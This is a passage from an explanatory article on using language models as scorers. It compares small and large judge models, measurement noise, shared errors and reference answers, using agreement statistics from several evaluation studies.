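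With enough data, an interval can show whether alpha reaches a threshold. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha for a single human annotator's grades was 0.571, with an interval from 0.535 to 0.604, clearly below Krippendorff's threshold of 0.667. Leaving out any one annotator moved alpha only to between 0.554 and 0.581. A random validation sample of 100 outputs with three harmful replies has too few of them to show whether agreement on harmful replies reaches a threshold, whichever coefficient the evaluator chooses. The evaluator has to find more harmful replies and have both models rate them.

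## Does model size explain the disagreement, and is the larger model right?

When a smaller model's rating differs from a larger model's, evaluators usually count the difference as the smaller model's error. This assumes that the disagreement comes from size and that the larger model is right. Early results supported these assumptions. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur et al., 2024) tested 13 models on marking answers to trivia questions, a task on which people agree closely. Only the best and largest models agreed reasonably well with people, but some smaller models still ranked the nine systems under test reasonably well.

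### Sixteen small models and two large ones

In *SLMJury*, sixteen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters rated the same conversations as GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. Each small model was compared with both large models on replies written by two different models, which gives four comparisons of 80 conversations each. The published figures are averages over these four. The table gives Spearman's rho for twelve of the sixteen small models. Its last column comes from the study's separate test on summaries.

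| Scorer | Parameters | Rho with the large scorers (conversations) | Rho with people (summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 0.074 | −0.013 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 0.055 | 0.078 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 0.050 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B | −0.034 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7B | 0.274 | 0.219 |
| Qwen3 | 4B | 0.431 | 0.430 |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 0.466 | 0.453 |
| Qwen3 | 14B | 0.550 | 0.487 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8B | 0.073 | 0.375 |
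| Phi-4-mini-Reasoning | 3.8B | 0.372 | 0.325 |
| Phi-4 | 14B | 0.215 | 0.520 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 14B | 0.570 | 0.479 |

Agreement with the large scorers rises steadily with size in the Qwen3 family but stays near zero in the Llama family. The Phi-4 rows are the clearest evidence that something other than size matters, because Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning have the same number of parameters but rhos of 0.215 and 0.570. The reasoning version had extra training and always works through a problem before answering. Even the 3.8-billion-parameter reasoning model agreed with the large scorers better than the ordinary 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 did.

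Small gaps in the table mean little. With 80 conversations, a rho of 0.55 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.38 to 0.69, and averaging four comparisons narrows that only somewhat. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-Reasoning are therefore tied, and the other statistics don't consistently favor either one. Qwen3-14B has the smallest mean squared error of the sixteen (1.003, so its scores are typically about a point off on a five-point scale), but a third model, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, has the highest kappa (0.434, compared with 0.364 for Qwen3-14B). One of the two large scorers is also a Qwen model, which may have helped the Qwen3 family, and the averages don't show agreement with each large scorer separately.

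Phi-4 agreed with people better than the other fifteen models did, but it ranked only ninth in agreement with the large scorers. *SLMJury* concludes that the two kinds of agreement demand different capabilities. That may be true, but agreement with people was measured on summaries and agreement with the large scorers on conversations, so the change of task could also explain the drop in rank.

The agreement rate is the simplest statistic in the study and the most misleading. It is the share of conversations that a model puts on the same side of the cut as the large scorers (4 or higher, or below 4). Qwen2.5-1.5B had an agreement rate of 70%, although its rho with the large scorers was 0.018 and its kappa 0.016. Eight of the sixteen models had agreement rates between 66% and 70%, and none of the eight had a rho above 0.22. The large scorers probably gave about 70% of the conversations a 4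 or higher, in which case a model that always gave a 4 or higher would agree with them about 70% of the time, whatever the conversations contained.

### With and without a reference answer

Size mattered much less when *SLMJury* gave the scorers the correct answer to a problem and asked only whether a solution had reached it. Phi-4-mini was right 88.2% of the time, and Phi-4, which is nearly four times as large, was right 89.6% of the time. The scorers in ListQA also had a reference list to compare with, and a 4-billion-parameter model ordered answers there almost exactly as GPT-OSS-120B did.

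*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a reference answer by comparing scores given with and without it. In each of the benchmark's 3,808 office tasks, such as checking whether a card payment looks unusual, a model must plan a series of calls to software tools. Six scorers, from GPT-OSS-20B to GPT-5.4, marked each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on four qualities: the choice of tools, their inputs, their order, and whether the plan covered the whole request.

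Without the correct plan in the prompt, scorers further apart in size agreed less. Across all 15 pairs of scorers, the rho between the gap in size and the pair's kappa was −0.825. With the plan, rho was −0.171, which is too weak to distinguish from no relation, and GPT-OSS-20B, the smallest scorer, agreed about as well with GPT-5.4 (kappa 0.419) as with GPT-OSS-120B (0.414), the larger model in its family.

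The first figure is less reliable than it looks. Three of the six models have undisclosed sizes, so the ranking by size is partly a guess. The 15 pairs also come from only six models, so a single unusual model affects five pairs.

Verma and colleagues also compared each scorer with a program that checks plans against the correct one, measuring agreement as 100% minus the average distance between the two marks. On the hardest requests, when the scorers weren't shown the correct plan, all six had similar agreement with the program, from 77.9% to 79.7% averaged over the five models that wrote the plans. They call this a ceiling that model capacity alone cannot overcome.

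The prompt for this condition may explain much of the convergence, because it told the scorers to give full marks by default. A scorer that gave every plan full marks would have an agreement equal to the plans' average mark, which was about 75.5%. On the plans that Llama 3.3 70B wrote, that agreement would be about 84.5%, and the best of the six scorers reached 84.6%. The scorers may have converged because they hardly distinguished between plans, in which case we can't tell from these figures how much model size matters.

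Changing the default to half marks raised agreement by 4 to 6 points on plans from the two weakest models but by at most one point on the rest. So the wording of the prompt is only part of the problem, which gives some support to Verma and colleagues' claim that the tasks themselves are hard to score without a reference.

They also switched off QwQ-32B's written reasoning, and its agreement with the program changed by at most 0.3 points. This contrasts with the large gap between Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning. Those two models also differ in training, which may explain the gap, although checking a plan and judging a conversation are different tasks.

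### Severity and discrimination

Larger models are not consistently stricter or more lenient either. Among Sunkavalli's twelve essay markers, one of Anthropic's larger models was stricter than the much cheaper Nova Lite and another was more lenient. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered the questions in two benchmarks and then scored one another's answers and their own. MT-Bench uses a scale from 1 to 10, and MindEval, which simulates sessions of mental health support, uses 1 to 5. The table gives each scorer's average over the five models, with the gap between the models it scored highest and lowest in brackets.

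| Scorer | MT-Bench | MindEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.96 (0.15) | 3.75 (0.78) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.79 (0.67) | 4.27 (1.29) |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.55 (2.58) | 3.38 (1.73) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.99 (2.72) | 3.45 (3.03) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.79 (2.69) | 3.23 (3.10) |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that strictness does not track capability. A model's strictness can also change between benchmarks. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient scorer on MT-Bench but one of the stricter ones on MindEval.

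The gaps in brackets roughly follow capability. Qwen 2.5 7B gave all five systems nearly the same average on MT-Bench, and it put itself joint first, although the panel placed it last. The three models at the bottom of the table separated the best system from the worst by more than 2.5 points. An evaluator who checked only whether the smallest scorer was too strict would have missed that it barely distinguished the systems, because its average is in the middle of the range.

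With only one model at each level, this suggests a pattern but doesn't establish a general rule. Qwen 2.5 7B is also much older than GPT-5.2, and most of the evidence on this question doesn't separate the effects of age and size. Developers have since replaced many of the models tested. Verma and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Zhu and colleagues used Sonnet 4.6, while *Agreement Without Alignment*, whose experiments date from October 2026, used Sonnet 5.5. A recent small model may be a better scorer than a large one from two years earlier, so an evaluator choosing between two current models can't rely on a coefficient published for their predecessors.

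### How noise within each scorer limits r

Some of the disagreement between two models comes from randomness in their scores. A model may give different scores when it rates the same output twice, and no other scorer can agree consistently with a score that is partly random.

Suppose each rating is the sum of a stable part, which the model would give on average over many runs, and noise that is new on every run. The *reliability* of a scorer is the stable share of the variance in its ratings, which is also the correlation to expect between two of its runs. Noise in one model's ratings is unrelated to noise in the other's, so it adds nothing to their covariance, the numerator of Pearson's r. But it does increase both standard deviations in the denominator. Therefore

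observed r = true r × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

where "true r" is the correlation between the stable parts. Charles Spearman, after whom rho is named, published this correction in 1904. With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the square root is √0.72 = 0.85. Two models with identical stable opinions would then show an r of only 0.85, and an observed r of 0.70 would correspond to a true r of 0.70 / 0.85 = 0.82.

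Averaging several runs of each model raises the highest possible r between them. The average of k runs has a reliability of k × rel / (1 + (k − 1) × rel), where rel is the reliability of one run. If single runs of the two models have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, averaging three runs of each raises these to 0.96 and 0.92, and the highest possible r rises from 0.85 to 0.94.

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three models three times each with the same prompts and settings and calculated Krippendorff's alpha between the runs. In the first task, the models decided whether a summary was consistent with its article. In the second, they chose the better of two conversations or called a tie.

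| Scorer | Summaries | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Scores from repeated runs of the 70-billion-parameter model agreed far less than those from the 32-billion one. Alpha between runs of one model is roughly its reliability, because the runs have the same average and spread. Even if the second and third models' scores correlated perfectly when averaged over many runs, single runs would correlate at only about √(0.51 × 0.56) = 0.53. The correlations of 0.55 and 0.57 in *SLMJury* may also understate its reasoning models' true correlations with the large scorers, because those models ran with random sampling too.

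Newer models seem steadier, though the evidence comes from a different task. When *Agreement Without Alignment* repeated its ratings of summaries on a five-point scale, two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 gave different scores 8.6% of the time, compared with 6.2% for the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5, 10.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 24.6% for GPT-6 Luna. The last two are both small-tier models, so price doesn't predict steadiness well either.

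Claude Haiku 4.5, also small, changed its score only 2.2% of the time, but it ran at temperature 0, which removes nearly all the randomness from a model's choice of words. This makes the repeat test uninformative. A model that gives a 3 and a 4 nearly equal probability will still return the same score nearly every time, so its measured reliability is close to 1, even though the score may depend on something as trivial as the order of the instructions. The evaluator can test for this by rewording the prompt slightly between runs.

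Haldar and Hockenmaier argue that switching off the randomness also makes a scorer less accurate, but in their results it lowered accuracy on the summaries by only 0.2 to 0.7 points compared with an ordinary single run. Taking the majority verdict of three ordinary runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points, which is a better argument for keeping the randomness and doing the extra runs.

### What agreement with a larger model says about accuracy

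Say that a smaller model correlates with a larger one at r = 0.98, and that the larger model correlates with human ratings at 0.50, about the level in Sunkavalli's study of essays. The smaller model's correlation with the human ratings must then be between

0.98 × 0.50 ± √[(1 − 0.98²) × (1 − 0.50²)]

which gives a range from 0.32 to 0.66. The smaller model could be clearly worse than the larger one, or clearly better. If the two models correlate at 0.90 instead, the range runs from 0.07 to 0.83 and is of almost no use. Agreement with a larger model is only strong evidence of accuracy if the larger model is itself very accurate.

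A cheaper scorer can be the better one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three low-priced language models with Jev and Perplexity's Decider, two of the models that return probabilities without writing text. On a set of essays by English learners, the Decider gave the exact human level 51.0% of the time, compared with 29.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 15.0% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 14.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Individual human raters matched the average of the others 51.4% of the time.

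Over the whole study, Gemini cost about 357 times as much as the Decider. An evaluator who used Gemini's ratings as the standard would have penalised the Decider for differing from Gemini in ways that brought it closer to the human marks.

Part of this advantage may come from rounding. Nearly half of the average human scores on these essays were halfway between two levels, and Rao and Callison-Burch rounded them up, which favours a more lenient scorer. They could not explain the Decider's result. On two sets of dialogues, the Decider did worse than all three language models.

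### Shared errors

The case for using a larger model as the reference would be stronger if two models that agreed were usually right. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on seven sets of outputs that people had rated on ordered levels. From each set they took the 12 wrong answers Jev had been most confident in (84 in all) and checked how the three language models had scored the same outputs. Of those 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer.

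The language models would sometimes repeat Jev's errors even if they erred independently. If every scorer tends to give a 3 where people give a 4, they will often make the same mistake. To estimate how often this happens, the study calculated how frequently each language model gave Jev's wrong answer to other outputs with the same question and human label. That rate was 50.3%, so the models repeated Jev's confident errors almost twice as often as independent errors would predict.

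More expensive models did hardly any better. When GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro took the place of their cheaper siblings, they repeated 94.8% of the errors, against an expected 52.0%. (Two of the three are older than the cheap models they replaced, so this is a test of price more than of progress.)

"Error" here means any disagreement with the human label, and those labels are sometimes uncertain. Six of the seven sets had several raters per output, and 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors in those sets were on outputs the raters disagreed about. In such cases, the model's reading may be defensible even if it differs from the label. This makes the 96.0% considerably weaker as evidence of plain mistakes, but the errors still matter to an evaluator who needs scores that match human ones.

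In all seven sets, the language models and Jev agreed with one another more than with the labels. On one set of assistant replies, for example, the average quadratically weighted kappa was 0.66 between two models and 0.31 between a model and the human labels. An evaluator who validated one of these models against another would have reported 0.66 and could easily have mistaken it for accuracy.

Shared errors also limit how much a larger model helps as a second opinion. In a *cascade*, a cheap model rates everything and passes the outputs it rates with low confidence to an expensive one. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated such cascades from the recorded verdicts. Even when they used the labels to choose the confidence cut-off, passing outputs to the more expensive language models never raised accuracy by more than 1.7 points over the best single model of either price tier. The cascades did save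 money, often matching the best language model's accuracy at less than half its cost.

### Raising agreement without raising accuracy

If models disagree because the instructions are vague, clearer instructions should make them agree more. *Agreement Without Alignment* identified the scoring-guide clauses on which five models disagreed most and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them without showing it human ratings. On a set of news summaries, ordinal alpha among the five models rose from 0.577 to 0.646. Their agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change (the difference in Kendall's tau was −0.007, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.021).

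As a control, the study rewrote the same number of other clauses in the same way. This barely changed alpha. Agreement with the experts was 0.022 higher than after the targeted rewriting, a difference at the edge of what chance could produce. On medical conversations and chat replies, the targeted rewriting had no clear effect on alpha or on agreement with the experts.

The likely reason is that a rewrite can make all the models adopt the same reading of an ambiguous clause, but the rewriting model has no information about which reading the experts intended. Disagreement between models is still useful for finding vague clauses, but someone who knows what the ratings are for has to decide what those clauses should mean.

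The same study also found a less ambiguous shared error. A reply meets one medical criterion only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed a reply that was only a follow-up question, so they agreed on a wrong verdict. Haiku's explanation correctly described the reply as failing the criterion, but its verdict was a pass, apparently because the criterion was negative.

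### When the reference is a program or a person

A reference that isn't a language model avoids some of these problems, but it also has to be right. In one plan that Verma and colleagues describe, the first two steps were in the reverse of the correct order, but neither depended on the other. The checking program gave the plan 0.33 for order, and QwQ-32B gave it full marks. Most people would probably agree with QwQ-32B.

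When the scorers could see the correct plan, QwQ-32B agreed best with the program, ahead of the two most expensive kinds of scorer. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the program less than when they had no correct plan to look at, by 1.5 and 3.9 points respectively. Verma and colleagues then gave Gemini the correct plan for a different request, and on medium and hard requests its agreement with the program was the same as when it had the right plan. Having a reference plan in the prompt seems to have changed Gemini's marks, whatever the plan contained.

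Annotators also reviewed the program's marks on 120 hard plans, one annotator to a plan, and overruled 35 of the 480 marks. GPT-OSS-120B came first against the corrected marks, with 79.4%, while GPT-5.4 had 71.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 68.0%. QwQ-32B lost its lead and also fell behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rho between the two rankings of the six scorers was only 0.26.

These figures need some caution. Correcting 35 of the 480 marks can lower a scorer's agreement by at most 7.3 points, but four of the six scorers fell by more than that, so the two rankings can't have come from the same calculation. The rankings are weak evidence that GPT-OSS-120B is the best scorer, and slightly better evidence that the choice of reference can decide which scorer looks best.

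### Labelling the disagreements

An evaluator with a small budget for human ratings can find out which of two models is more accurate by having people rate only the outputs on which the models disagree. Suppose both models give pass-or-fail verdicts on 500 outputs and differ on 40. Exactly one model is right on each of those 40, and on the other 460 both are right or both are wrong, so only the 40 can create a difference in accuracy. If people side with the larger model on 22 and the smaller on 18, the larger model is ahead by 4 outputs in 500, or 0.8 percentage points, and a split that close could easily be chance. If they side with the larger model on 35, the evaluator has a good reason to keep paying for the larger model.

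You can't estimate either model's accuracy from the 40 labels alone, because all the shared errors are among the 460 outputs the models agree on. People need to rate a random sample of those too. If 5 out of 50 are wrong, both models are wrong on roughly 10% of the outputs they agree on, or about 46, which is more than the 40 they disagree on. Replacing the smaller model with the larger one would not fix any of these shared errors.
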